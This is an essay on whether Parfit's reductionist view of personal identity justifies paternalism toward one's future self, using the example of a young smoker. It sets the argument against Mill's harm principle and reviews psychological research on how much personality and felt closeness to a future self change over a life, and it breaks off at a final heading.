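# Future selves as other people: does reductionism about personal identity justify paternalism?

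## When does hurting yourself count as hurting someone else?

Paternalism is interference with what a person does, against her will, for her own good. Liberal writers on law and medicine mostly oppose it for competent adults, who in their view may ruin their own health but not their neighbours'. This position depends on a distinction between oneself and other people. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that this distinction is less sharp than it seems, because the links between a person now and the same person decades later can grow so weak that harming the later one is, morally, a good deal like harming somebody else.

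One of Parfit's examples is a boy who takes up smoking, knowing that it may make him ill in fifty years but barely troubled by the thought. Suppose that as an old man he spends his last year short of breath. Leaving aside anyone who suffered from breathing his smoke or watching him die, the ordinary view is that he harmed only himself, because the person who smoked is the person who became ill. Parfit used the case to argue that the boy's choice is morally wrong, and that others may have reason to stop him. The principle that protects the boy's choice explains why someone would resist this conclusion, and the theory of what makes the boy and the old man one person explains why someone would accept it.

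### The harm principle

The principle comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good, bodily or moral, is not reason enough, because "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." By power Mill meant legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, but not persuasion. The smoker's friends may argue with him, plead with him and give him unwanted advice, but they may not force him to stop or punish him for carrying on.

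In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill's harm principle combines two claims. Hardly anyone disputes the first, that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion. The debate is over the second, that a person's own good never does.

Mill exempted children from his principle because they need protection against their own actions as well as other people's. He would not have objected to a law that took cigarettes from a twelve-year-old boy, so Parfit's example as it stands may fall outside the principle. Testing the principle requires an adult smoker, so from here on he is eighteen and of sound mind, and has read the warning on the packet. He falls ill at sixty-eight.

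Mill also considered the objection that nobody harms only himself. A man who drinks away his wages hurts his children and his creditors. Mill agreed that society may punish this man, but for failing them rather than for drinking. It could punish him just the same if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. Conduct stops being a private matter when it breaks a definite obligation to others or does them definite damage. Short of that, Mill thought, society can put up with the inconvenience for the sake of freedom. On this view, society should not interfere with a smoker who has no dependants and no debts.

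In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Dominic Wilkinson (2023), a doctor and medical ethicist at Oxford, identifies two main arguments in Mill for protecting individual liberty. The first is that people benefit from forming their own opinions and acting on them. Mill thought that judgement, foresight and self-control grow only with use, like muscles, and that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Custom offers some guidance because it records what other people have learnt, but their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or it may suit them and not him. Mill even claimed that a person's own way of arranging his life is the best one simply because it is his own.

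The second argument, which Mill called the strongest of all, is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill said that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and cares far more how things turn out. Outsiders have to rely on general rules, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for this person. Too often the public considers only its own distaste for the conduct.

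Critics attacked this second argument early. Dworkin cites James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian contemporary of Mill's, who saw no proof that most adults know and pursue their interests so well that compulsion could never help them. He also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires. That complaint has some force in the case of an eighteen-year-old, whose desires have fifty years to change. Dworkin concludes that an argument from error can support only a presumption against paternalism, because those who interfere will sometimes be right. Mill's absolute prohibition needs another basis, and Dworkin finds it in the idea that coercing a person for her own good denies that she is an independent agent. In the case of smoking, the prohibition on paternalism has to rest mainly on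 this idea, because doctors do know the medical facts, though they have no special authority on whether the pleasure is worth the risk.

### Hard and soft paternalism

Dworkin later gave a fuller definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if three things hold:

1. What she does interferes with his liberty or autonomy.
2. She does it without his consent.
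3. She does it only because she believes it will improve his welfare, or otherwise promote his interests, values or good.

Under the third condition, the same law can be paternalistic or not, depending on the reason for it. A legislature that requires motorcyclists to wear helmets for their own safety is acting paternalistically. Dworkin reports that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law on the ground that riders without helmets might end up needing public support. He thought this reasoning dubious, but it appeals to the interests of other people, so it is not a paternalistic justification.

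Paternalism comes in a soft and a hard form. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) defines the soft form as the doctrine that interfering with a person for his own good is justifiable only where his choice was not substantially voluntary. In Mill's standard example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because (in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version) he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would grab him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him even then.

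A soft paternalist would ask whether the smoker understands the risk and whether he is already addicted. If he understands it and this is his first packet, only a hard paternalist would stop him, and Mill's principle rules out hard paternalism. So the principle forbids interfering with him unless the person he is harming is, in whatever sense matters here, somebody else.

### Reductionism about personal identity

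Parfit explored what makes the old man the same person as the eighteen-year-old by imagining a machine called the Teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells, destroying his brain and body in the process. The scanner sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like his, including the cut he got shaving that morning. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and has no doubt who he is. Some readers think the traveller made a quick trip to Mars, while others think he died and a copy took his place.

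In a later version of the case, a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him, but it damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. Over an intercom he talks to his replica on Mars. The two are different people, since if one pinches himself, the other feels nothing. But the replica loves the traveller's wife, will help to bring up his children, and has all the drafts and intentions he needs to finish the traveller's book. Parfit argued that the man on Earth ought to regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival, though it is natural to think he faces something almost as bad as ordinary death.

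That verdict rests on reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological relations, such as the same brain continuing to work or memories and character carrying over. On this view, someone who knew everything about the cells and memories in the story would have nothing left to find out, and the question "is it really him?" could be empty. Parfit compared it with asking whether a club that stops meeting and re-forms years later, with some of the old members and rules, is the very same club. The rival view is that identity is a further fact, such as the presence of a soul, and that in every possible case it holds either completely or not at all.

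Reductionists accept that people exist, but they disagree about which relations make someone the same person over time. A reductionist who requires the same brain will say that the traveller died. Parfit added a separate claim, that identity is not what matters in survival. The psychological relations matter, whether or not they amount to identity. He argued that anyone who rejects the soul, or anything like it, must accept this, and he acknowledged that some philosophers disagreed. The case against the smoker depends on both reductionism and this further claim.

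Parfit also considers a doubt about using imaginary cases. He quotes the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who suspected that people draw more from science fiction than it can support, since our words developed to serve ordinary needs and may not apply clearly to cases this strange. Parfit replies that our strong reactions to such stories reveal what we believe about ourselves, and that these beliefs also cover real lives. The doubt applies less to the smoker, whose case involves fifty years of ordinary life and no imaginary machine.

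### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit distinguished two psychological relations. One is *psychological connectedness*, which consists of direct psychological links between a person at two times. Such a link holds when she remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or trait. There may be thousands of these links or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees.

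Parfit calls connectedness *strong* when there are enough direct links, though he admits that nobody can say precisely how many are enough. He says there are enough if the links over a day number at least half of those that hold over every day in nearly every actual life. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. His earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* compares continuity to being related to someone, which is as true of a remote cousin as of a mother, and connectedness to being closely related, which is not true of the cousin.

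A simplified example shows how the two can differ. Suppose that ten links hold over every day in nearly every actual life, so that five are enough for strong connectedness. Suppose also that one man changes unrealistically fast. On any day he has ten features, such as memories, beliefs or traits. One of them, a love of the sea, is permanent. Each night he loses the three oldest of the other nine and gains three new ones.

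| Day | Features he has | Shared with the day before | Shared with day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sea, 1–9 | – | – |
| 1 | sea, 4–12 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | sea, 7–15 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | sea, 10–18 | 7 | 1 |

Seven links join each day to the next, well over the five needed for strong connectedness, so the man on day 3 is fully continuous with the man on day 0. Their only direct link is a love of the sea. Identity carries across a chain: if A is the same person as B, and B as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness does not, just as "lives within a mile of" does not, so Parfit could not use it as the test of identity, and the psychological version of reductionism uses continuity instead. He wrote that he was the same person he had been twenty years before, though he was no longer strongly connected to himself then.

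Real people do not lose most of their psychological links in three days, but they could lose them gradually. Someone who lost one link in every 6,000 each day, at random, would notice no change from one morning to the next, and her day-to-day connections would stay far above Parfit's threshold of a half. Yet after fifty years, or about 18,260 days, she would have fewer than one in twenty of the links she started with. This calculation treats all links as equally fragile, which is surely false, since some traits last a lifetime. It also doesn't show how much adults really change, which is a question for psychologists.

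Even for Parfit, the smoker at eighteen and the patient at sixty-eight are the same person, because an unbroken run of ordinary days joins them. He speaks of an "earlier self" and a "later self" the way historians speak of medieval England and post-imperial England, which are periods of a single country. The division is useful because the ties between the two periods are weaker than the ties within each.

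Reductionism makes Mill's wording awkward. He wanted to leave personal decisions with "those who are to abide the consequences". If an eighteen-year-old smokes, the person who will bear the consequences is a man of sixty-eight who may share few of his memories and fewer of his wishes, and who has no say in the decision. Wilkinson notes that a reductionist could say either that paternalism is easier to justify than Mill allowed, or that stopping the smoker is not really paternalism, because it protects someone who is relevantly like another person.

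Mill's two reasons do not settle the matter, because they support different answers here. The eighteen-year-old knows his own feelings better than any official does, but only his feelings at eighteen. Mill partly recognised this problem. In a discussion of economic policy that Dworkin quotes, he made an exception to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. The exception covers someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him at some distant time, because such a judgement has no experience behind it. A first cigarette is not irrevocable, though fifty years of smoking nearly are. The value of individuality, however, supports protecting the choice. Choosing a plan of life means choosing for one's later self, and a plan that could not affect that self would hardly be a plan. Does the harm principle still protect a choice when its bad effects fall on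 a later self to whom the chooser is only weakly connected?

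## How does Parfit argue that we should stop people from harming their future selves?

Parfit thought that others should stop the smoker, by coercion if necessary. He argued that ruining one's old age for the sake of small pleasures in youth is seriously wrong, and that people may prevent serious wrongs. This argument does not rely on Mill's principle.

He took eleven years to reach this conclusion. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit applied degrees of connectedness to punishment, promises and fair shares, but he did not discuss imprudence. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, suggested that knowingly harming one's own future might be immoral. He ended by asking whether this would strengthen or weaken the case for paternalism, and gave no answer. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answered that it would strengthen it. "Great imprudence" is his term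 for knowingly bringing great suffering on oneself later for small benefits now. With that term in place, his argument has eight steps:

1. A person's reasons for special concern about her own future are psychological connectedness and continuity, and not identity as such.
2. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is usually much weaker over forty years than over a day.
3. It is not irrational to care less about part of one's future if one of the reasons for caring about it will hold to a lesser degree.
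4. So it is not always irrational to do what one knows will be much worse for oneself in the distant future.
5. Great imprudence still calls for criticism.
6. Since we cannot always criticise it as irrational, we should criticise it as immoral. If it would be wrong to treat someone else in a certain way, it is wrong to treat one's future self in that way.
7. People may prevent others from doing what is seriously wrong, and often they have a duty to.
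8. So people should prevent great imprudence, even by coercion.

### Caring less about a distant future

Parfit's opponent is the self-interest theorist, who holds that a rational person aims above all to make her own life go as well as possible and cares equally about every part of it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that this equal concern was perhaps the most prominent element in the ordinary idea of rationality. On this view, a person may give less weight to distant events because they might never happen, but not simply because they are distant. Someone who puts off a painful operation, knowing that the delay will make it hurt more, is therefore irrational.

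Parfit agreed, for the sake of argument, that distance in time alone is no reason to care less about a future self. But connectedness usually weakens over time, and he counted it among the *prudential unity relations*, the relations that give a person reason for special concern about a particular future self. To support this, he described someone who learns that in two days she will remember only what happens to her tomorrow. Her memories will still overlap from each day to the next, so her memory will stay continuous. If only continuity mattered, the news should not trouble her, yet most people would deeply regret such a loss. A person could also stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity, and she would regret that too.

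If connectedness is one of a person's two reasons for caring about her future, then she can rationally care less about the parts of it to which she will be less connected. Parfit called this a discount rate, the economists' term for counting later costs and benefits at less than their full value. His version depends on connectedness, not time. It makes hardly any difference over a month but a large one over forty years.

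Parfit first defended this discount with a general rule that a person can rationally give an important relation less weight where it is weaker. Friendship and complicity in a crime both work this way. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the rule begs the question. Parfit's opponents think that connectedness is an exception to it, so examples of other relations cannot show that they are wrong. Parfit accepted the objection and appealed to a case instead. Suppose a person will have one day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. She is strongly connected to herself tomorrow, but much less connected to herself in forty years. Since connectedness is one of her reasons for concern, he wrote, it cannot be irrational for her to care less about the later day.

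This comes close to asserting the point, and in 1982 Parfit himself described a way to resist it. Some relations may matter fully above a certain threshold, and an ordinary life may always contain enough connectedness to stay above it. But this reply shows only that a person *may* care equally about her whole future, while self-interest theorists have to show that she *must*.

They might reply that all the parts of her future are equally hers. Parfit returned to his comparison with relatives. If a man leaves more to his children than to his cousins, the cousins can't demand equal shares on the ground that they are equally his relatives. If they could, the birds outside his window could demand equal shares too, since he and they have a common ancestor. Parfit thought that "my old age will be just as much me" is true in the same trivial way.

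Parfit gave no formula for how much imprudence the discount excuses. He rejected as too crude the idea that survival with half the usual connections is half as good, because a person may be glad to lose some features, such as laziness or a nicotine addiction. Invented numbers can still illustrate the discount. Suppose that half of the smoker's reason to care about his old age comes from continuity, which stays complete, and half from connectedness, which has fallen to a fifth by the time he is sixty-eight. He may then count harms in old age at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of their full size.

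| Pleasure of smoking | Harm in old age | Harm after the discount | Is smoking irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9 | No, though it is worse for him |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | Yes |

Even if he had no connectedness left, the larger harm would still count as 50. On these numbers, the discount excuses moderate imprudence but not great imprudence, the kind Parfit wanted to condemn on moral grounds.

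Parfit saw part of this problem. He wrote that great imprudence is irrational if the discount is too steep, and he admitted that his theory needs to explain what "too steep" means. A more radical view, which he called the Extreme Claim, would excuse even the worst imprudence. It holds that if there is no soul or other further fact, nobody has any reason for special concern about her own future. The philosopher John Perry came close to this view. He held that a person has only the same reason to prevent her own future pain as to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain will get in the way of her present projects.

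In 1982 Parfit rejected such claims as too strong. He compared the further fact to the sun, and continuity to a moon that is barely visible by day but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets. Two years later he accepted that an opponent could reply, "Night is not day." He had found no argument to refute either the Extreme Claim or the moderate view that connectedness and continuity do give reasons for concern. So he claimed only that we cannot call *all* great imprudence irrational.

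### From foolish to wrong

When people call someone who wrecks his own future a fool, an idiot or a mug, they are accusing him of being irrational. If that accusation fails, Parfit thought, "imprudent" may become like "unchaste", which for many people now describes conduct without condemning it. He didn't want this, because he thought great imprudence always sad and often, as with smoking, tragic. He proposed that morality should "annex the territory" that the theory of rationality had given up. Traditional morality included a few duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents or preserving one's purity. It seldom included a general duty not to harm one's own future, partly, he thought, because nobody needed one while everyone considered such harm irrational.

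But something can be tragic without being wrong. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers complained that Parfit assumes that all great imprudence needs criticism. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2012) replied that Parfit wanted to keep personal likes and dislikes apart from objective reasons. This fairly describes Parfit's aim, but it doesn't give an objective reason to criticize all great imprudence.

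Parfit offered two possible reasons. One is impartial concern for welfare. If a smoker gives himself a great burden in old age for a smaller benefit now, he increases total suffering, and it is no excuse that he is the only one who suffers. This reason doesn't depend on connectedness, so it applies as much to a harm that arrives tomorrow as to an equal harm in fifty years. But it seems to rule out too much. Someone who gives up a large benefit so that a friend can have a slightly smaller one also lowers total welfare, yet most people would call her generous. Those who reject a general duty to maximize total welfare have no reason to accept one that applies only to their own old age.

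The other reason is a special obligation. People owe particular care to their parents, children, pupils, patients and clients, and Parfit suggested that a person's relation to her own future could create a similar duty. This is in tension with his 1973 assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it can more plausibly seem less important. He gave our duties to relatives and friends as examples. We may owe less to distant relatives, and nothing to very distant ones. If duties to oneself work the same way, the smoker owes least to the man of sixty-eight, whom Parfit wanted to protect. The comparison with clients avoids this problem, because a lawyer owes her client the same care whether or not she feels close to him. Parfit didn't say which comparison he preferred. Either way, the smoker would still have the ordinary duty not to harm strangers. Parfit relied on that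 duty in his final formula, which forbids doing to a future self what it would be wrong to do to anyone else.

This formula is easier to accept if one thinks of the old man as a later self, since the boy's attitude to the man who will suffer resembles his attitude to other people. Parfit's views on punishment also support it. He imagined a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that, at twenty, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thought that the old man might not deserve punishment now, because his links to the young man are so weak. He compared a later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves more or less punishment depending on how far he was involved. The same reasoning answers the common charge that a smoker with lung disease brought it on himself. If the laureate is barely responsible for the brawl, a man of sixty-eight who has changed as much is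 barely responsible for the cigarettes he smoked at eighteen.

### Future selves and future generations

Parfit also wrote that if we care little about ourselves in the distant future, our future selves are like future generations. We can harm them, and they cannot defend themselves because they don't exist yet. They also have no vote, so their interests need special protection.

Parfit compared future selves with future generations to make it easier to believe that harming one's future self is wrong, not to prove it. In 1973 he had warned that two relations can have the same form without being morally equivalent, because their content may differ. One difference here is that a future self usually has a younger self to look after it. Most young adults care at least a little about their own old age, and many save for it. People who will be born in 2200 have no younger selves alive today to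 do this for them. So the comparison works best for people who care little or not at all about their own future, like Parfit's smoker.

The analogy with future generations also supports something weaker than a ban on self-harm. People who want to protect future generations from debt or pollution usually ask governments to count those generations' interests, not to avoid every policy that will burden them in some way. Similarly, the smoker ought to give his old age some weight, but he might do so and still decide to smoke.

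### Why wrongness is not enough

Parfit imagined the person he wanted to coerce objecting, "If I am only harming myself, I have the right to act irrationally." He thought this reply had some force, because people have no general right to stop others from being irrational. But he believed they do have a general right to stop others from acting wrongly. He allowed that this right may not cover minor wrongs, but he thought it cannot be wrong to prevent serious ones, and that doing so is often a duty.

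The general claim that an act's wrongness is a reason to prevent it by force is hard to accept. Betraying a spouse or abandoning a dying friend can be seriously wrong, but few people think that neighbours or the police may use force to prevent either. Most people do accept force to stop an assault, but there the attacker is about to violate a right of the victim, who has not consented. Mill would not have accepted wrongness alone as a reason for compulsion, since he required harm to someone else. To persuade him, Parfit would have to show that the smoker harms someone other than himself, and calling smoking wrong does not show this.

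Parfit limited his claim. He wrote that autonomy does not include the right to impose great harm on oneself "for no good reason". This leaves people free to do themselves smaller harms, such as getting a bad tattoo or skipping the dentist. It is less clear how the limit applies to money. In 1982 Parfit described a young man who saves nothing, although the money would do him more good when he is old and poorer. He called this open to criticism but did not say whether the state should make the man save.

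The condition "for no good reason" is more problematic. It presumably exempts a doctor who risks her life in an epidemic, and perhaps a mountaineer. Smokers are a harder case. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits the image they want to have of themselves, knowing that older people tend to regret starting. An official who decides that this is not a good reason overrides their own view of what is good for them, which Arneson calls the essence of paternalism. People generally accept such judgements when the victim is someone else. Courts, for example, often decide whether a factory owner had a good enough reason to expose his neighbours to danger. So this condition, too, works only if the later self already counts as another person.

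Calling imprudence immoral rather than irrational also removes one justification for paternalism. Mistaken reasoning can make a choice less voluntary. As long as people thought that neglecting one's old age was a mistake in reasoning, a soft paternalist could use this to justify stopping the smoker. If the smoker can discount his old age without making any mistake, the soft paternalist can no longer argue this way.

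Finally, Parfit did not reject two well-known objections to paternalism. The first is that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes. This objection is strong when the mistake soon becomes clear, as with a bad investment or a hangover. It is weaker for the smoker, who learns his lesson when he is ill and it can no longer protect him, so that, in Parfit's language, one self makes the mistake and another learns from it.

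The second objection is that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake. Parfit's own argument adds to this difficulty, because outsiders would have to estimate the medical risk, and perhaps also how much the smoker will change and whether his reasons for smoking are good enough. Parfit did not explain how to weigh these objections against the wrong of harming one's future self. Wilkinson's identity-relative paternalism partly fills this gap, because on his view the case for interfering grows stronger as the links to the later self weaken.

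### Regan and Feinberg

Like Parfit, the American legal scholar Donald Regan connected paternalism with personal identity. His *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), published a year before *Reasons and Persons*, expanded his earlier essay on justifications for paternalism. Many readers of the first version had not noticed that its two main arguments were independent, so Regan stressed that the three main sections of the new one were separable. He wrote that he had reached no general conclusions he felt much confidence in, and suspected that he had not been daring enough in rejecting common premises.

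Motorcycle helmet rules are a popular example of the idea that paternalism protects a future self. Santa Clara University's *For Your Own Good*, an article for general readers, points out that a rider who refuses to wear a helmet is more likely to wear one after an accident. On this view, a helmet rule protects his future self from his present foolishness.

Parfit's argument about smoking does not transfer easily to this case. The rider at breakfast is strongly connected to the patient in hospital that evening, unless a brain injury has destroyed the links between them. Most accidents instead change how much he values a helmet. This is a small example of an *evaluative shift*, a change in what a person values between making a choice and living with its consequences. A rule based on such a shift may not need a theory of personal identity.

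The philosopher Joel Feinberg had an answer to arguments of this kind. In *Harm to Self*, he defended a right of personal sovereignty. If a man risks his life through his own rashness, Feinberg wrote, that life "belongs to him and to no one else", so the decision is his. As Arneson explains Feinberg's position, this authority extends over time, and the present self is the rightful caretaker of the future self's interests. A young woman may choose not to save for old age, or sign a contract that will still bind her when she regrets it. Arneson says that this kind of self-determination "subordinates the future self to the present self". On this view, neither the smoker's later regret nor the fact that he will have changed gives anyone the right to stop him now.

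Feinberg protected a choice only if it was voluntary enough, and he demanded more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. A first cigarette would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a first beer. His prohibition also covered only the criminal law, and he accepted that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage people, for their own good, from smoking.

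Feinberg assumes that the old man's life belongs to the young man because it is all one life. Parfit could reply that this fact is as trivial as the fact that cousins are relatives. But sovereignty concerns who may decide, and Parfit's favourite comparison, between a person and a nation, suggests that someone can keep the right to decide through great changes. A government may borrow money that its citizens will have to repay in fifty years, when most of today's voters will be dead. Other countries may call this unjust to the later citizens, but most people would not think it gave those countries the right to invade. Similarly, the smoker could wrong his later self, as Parfit claimed, without other people having a right to stop him.

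Arneson gives a different argument against sovereignty. He thinks that Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best available, but that they fail. Rights protect interests, and an interference can damage an interest a little or a great deal. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts limits people's control of their lives far less than a religious government that dictates almost every important choice. When the harm is enormous and the interference slight, Arneson considers it fanatical to insist on the right. He believes that paternalism is sometimes acceptable and even required, though not that it is generally a good policy. His essay supports this view only in part, by arguing that the principled case against hard paternalism fails. Weighing the harm against the interference does not require treating the old smoker as a different person from the young one.

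## How much do people change over an adult life?

Parfit's argument works only if connectedness is much weaker over forty years than over a day, and whether it is depends on how people change. Psychologists have studied how much personality is likely to shift, how close people feel to their future selves, and what kinds of change would make a family say that a relative is no longer the same person. This research bears on Parfit's premise, but it does not measure connectedness as he defined it, because psychologists cannot count the memories, beliefs and intentions that link a woman of twenty to the same woman at sixty.

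### Personality and values

Most research on personality uses the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers track changes in these traits with two statistics. *Rank-order stability* is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the earlier scores do not predict the later ones. *Mean-level change* is the change in the group's average score. If everyone grew calmer with age by the same amount, the average would change but rank-order stability would still be 1.

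Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a post on a researcher's blog, reanalysed an old study by Crook and estimated rank-order stability as a correlation of .96 over one year. If people went on changing at that rate, the correlation would be about .65 after ten years and, by the same arithmetic, about .2 after forty. Someone who is now more outgoing than 84 per cent of people would, on average, be more outgoing than 74 per cent in ten years and 58 per cent in forty.

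The forty-year figure is probably too low. It assumes that change goes on at a constant rate, which may be wrong, according to a caveat in the post. Results from medical students suggest that it is wrong. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the correlations averaged .68 between the first and third years and .69 between the third and sixth. If these losses accumulated, the correlation over all six years would be .47, but it was .56 among the 244 students tested in both the first and sixth years. Part of the difference arises because people answer a questionnaire slightly differently each time, and multiplying the two correlations counts that noise twice. Some students may also have changed and then changed back.

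*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022), the main recent meta-analysis, found that narrow aspects of personality are less stable than broad traits. Parfit's links, such as wanting a cigarette or wanting to be a novelist, are narrower still, so the stability of broad traits probably overstates how many of these links survive.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on averages. It combines eight long-running surveys from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants, and estimates the average level of each trait at every age from 15 to 90. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The last two columns scale down the average yearly change, though the real rate of change varies with age.

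| Trait | Change from 15 to 90 | Average over ten years | Average over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Even the largest average shift over forty years, a drop in extraversion, would move someone only from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Some people changed much more than this, but in opposite directions, so their changes offset each other in the average.

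Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) reported no significant personality change over twelve years in the German survey, one of the eight that Wright and colleagues used. But the yearly rates Wright and colleagues found imply shifts of only 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations over that period, so the two papers' findings about any one decade differ less than their titles suggest.

Less is known about values, which matter more to the smoker. Big Five questionnaires don't measure whether he still thinks, at sixty-eight, that the pleasure of smoking was worth it. The only measure close to a value in the work of Wright and colleagues was the importance of religion, which rose by 0.35 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90 and fluctuated less than any of the other 31 variables. If the finding in the title of *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* is right, stable traits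 don't guarantee stable opinions.

### Feeling close to a future self

Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, developed a simple way to measure how close people feel to their future selves. They showed Stanford students seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost completely overlapping, and asked which pair best showed how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. In a later session, 65 of the students made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Those who had felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often (a correlation of .42). How much they said they cared about their future selves did not significantly predict their choices, which makes the study hard to use in support of Parfit, whose argument is about concern.

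In another of their experiments, 40 people judged whether each of 96 trait words described them now and whether it would in ten years. Those who felt more similar to their future selves gave more matching answers, but the correlation was only .34. The researchers also surveyed 155 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 20 to 86. People who felt more similar to their future selves had more assets, even after allowing for age (.23). The researchers noted that the link might run the other way, since it is easier to identify with a future self who will be well off.

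The correlation has held up in bigger samples. In late 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked 6,394 Americans how connected they felt to the person they expected to be in five years, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. People who felt more connected were again better off financially, although adjusting for income, education, money habits and similar factors removed about two-thirds of the association. Wu and Fung (2024), in *Future Self Continuity and Aging Preparation Across Cultures*, found that people who felt more connected also prepared more for old age, both in a sample of 117 older Australians and in one of 2,940 adults in five other places. Most of the Americans felt close to their future selves, with a median answer of 80 and a most common answer of 100.

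Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked 39 students at Northwestern University to rate how connected they felt to themselves in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and the ratings fell with distance. The students also named the sum at each date that would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. Each student tended to discount money most steeply over the periods in which they expected to change most (the median correlation was −.65). A second study, with 28 students, found a similar pattern for extra good days at work, which can't be saved as money can.

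When students were compared with one another, however, those who expected to change a lot over twenty years were not reliably more impatient over that period than those who expected to change little. An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found the same. Bartels and Rips thought that people use the scale differently, so that one student's drop of 20 points may mean as much as another's drop of 8. That is plausible, but they admitted that their own method has a weakness too, because anything that falls quickly at first and then levels off, including people's sense of time, would produce the same correlation.

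They therefore ran three more studies about invented characters who go through a life-changing event, such as a religious conversion, at different ages. Participants preferred the characters to receive benefits before the change and burdens after it. Parfit's smoker also leaves the harm to the person he will become, though he is choosing for himself and not for an invented character.

Experiments that try to change how connected people feel to their future selves have had mixed results. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) found that people who felt less continuity with their future selves, including those whose sense of it the researchers had lowered, were more willing to take a smaller reward sooner. The 2019 review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counted eleven experiments that had tried to strengthen people's connection to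 the future, ten of them successfully. That count may overstate the effect, since journals publish successes more readily than failures. *Letters to our Future Selves?* describes two large, preregistered attempts to repeat experiments in which people wrote to their future selves, and these cast doubt on the benefits. In 2026, SCORE, a project that re-tests published findings in the social sciences, failed to replicate a finding from Bartels and Urminsky's *To Know and to Care* (2015). Reminding people what else they could do with their money still made them less willing to buy, but the effect was no stronger among those who felt connected to their future selves.

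So the link between feeling connected to one's future self and saving looks reliable, but whether strengthening the feeling changes behaviour is in some doubt. Even if both hold, they would not show that the feeling tracks the number of direct psychological links between present and future selves. In *Time Metrics Matter*, Lewis and Oyserman (2015) made people feel more or less connected to their future selves by changing the unit, such as days or years, in which they thought about the time ahead, which gave them no new memories or beliefs. Urminsky and Bartels add that the number of features a person shares with a later self is not always the best predictor of how continuous people judge the two to be.

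The questionnaires also mix several things together. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* reviewed 71 articles and distinguished how similar or connected people feel to their future selves, how vividly they imagine them and how much they like them. A woman can picture herself at seventy clearly and fondly and still turn out to have few of the same opinions at that age.

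### Expecting to stay the same

People may also feel close to their future selves because they underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. People of all ages reported a good deal of past change but expected relatively little in the future.

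People who expect to change little may not always be mistaken. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, participants aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but did not expect to become more so. One meta-analysis had found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, so they may have known how that trait usually develops.

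Wright and colleagues give some support to Quoidbach's side. They asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90, and the respondents rated personality as changing less than almost everything else on the list. In the surveys, however, the Big Five had changed about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more. Unlike Quoidbach's study, this one asked about people in general rather than the respondents themselves, but it still suggests that an eighteen-year-old's confidence that he will be much the same at sixty-eight is weak evidence that he will be.

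### Treating a future self like someone else

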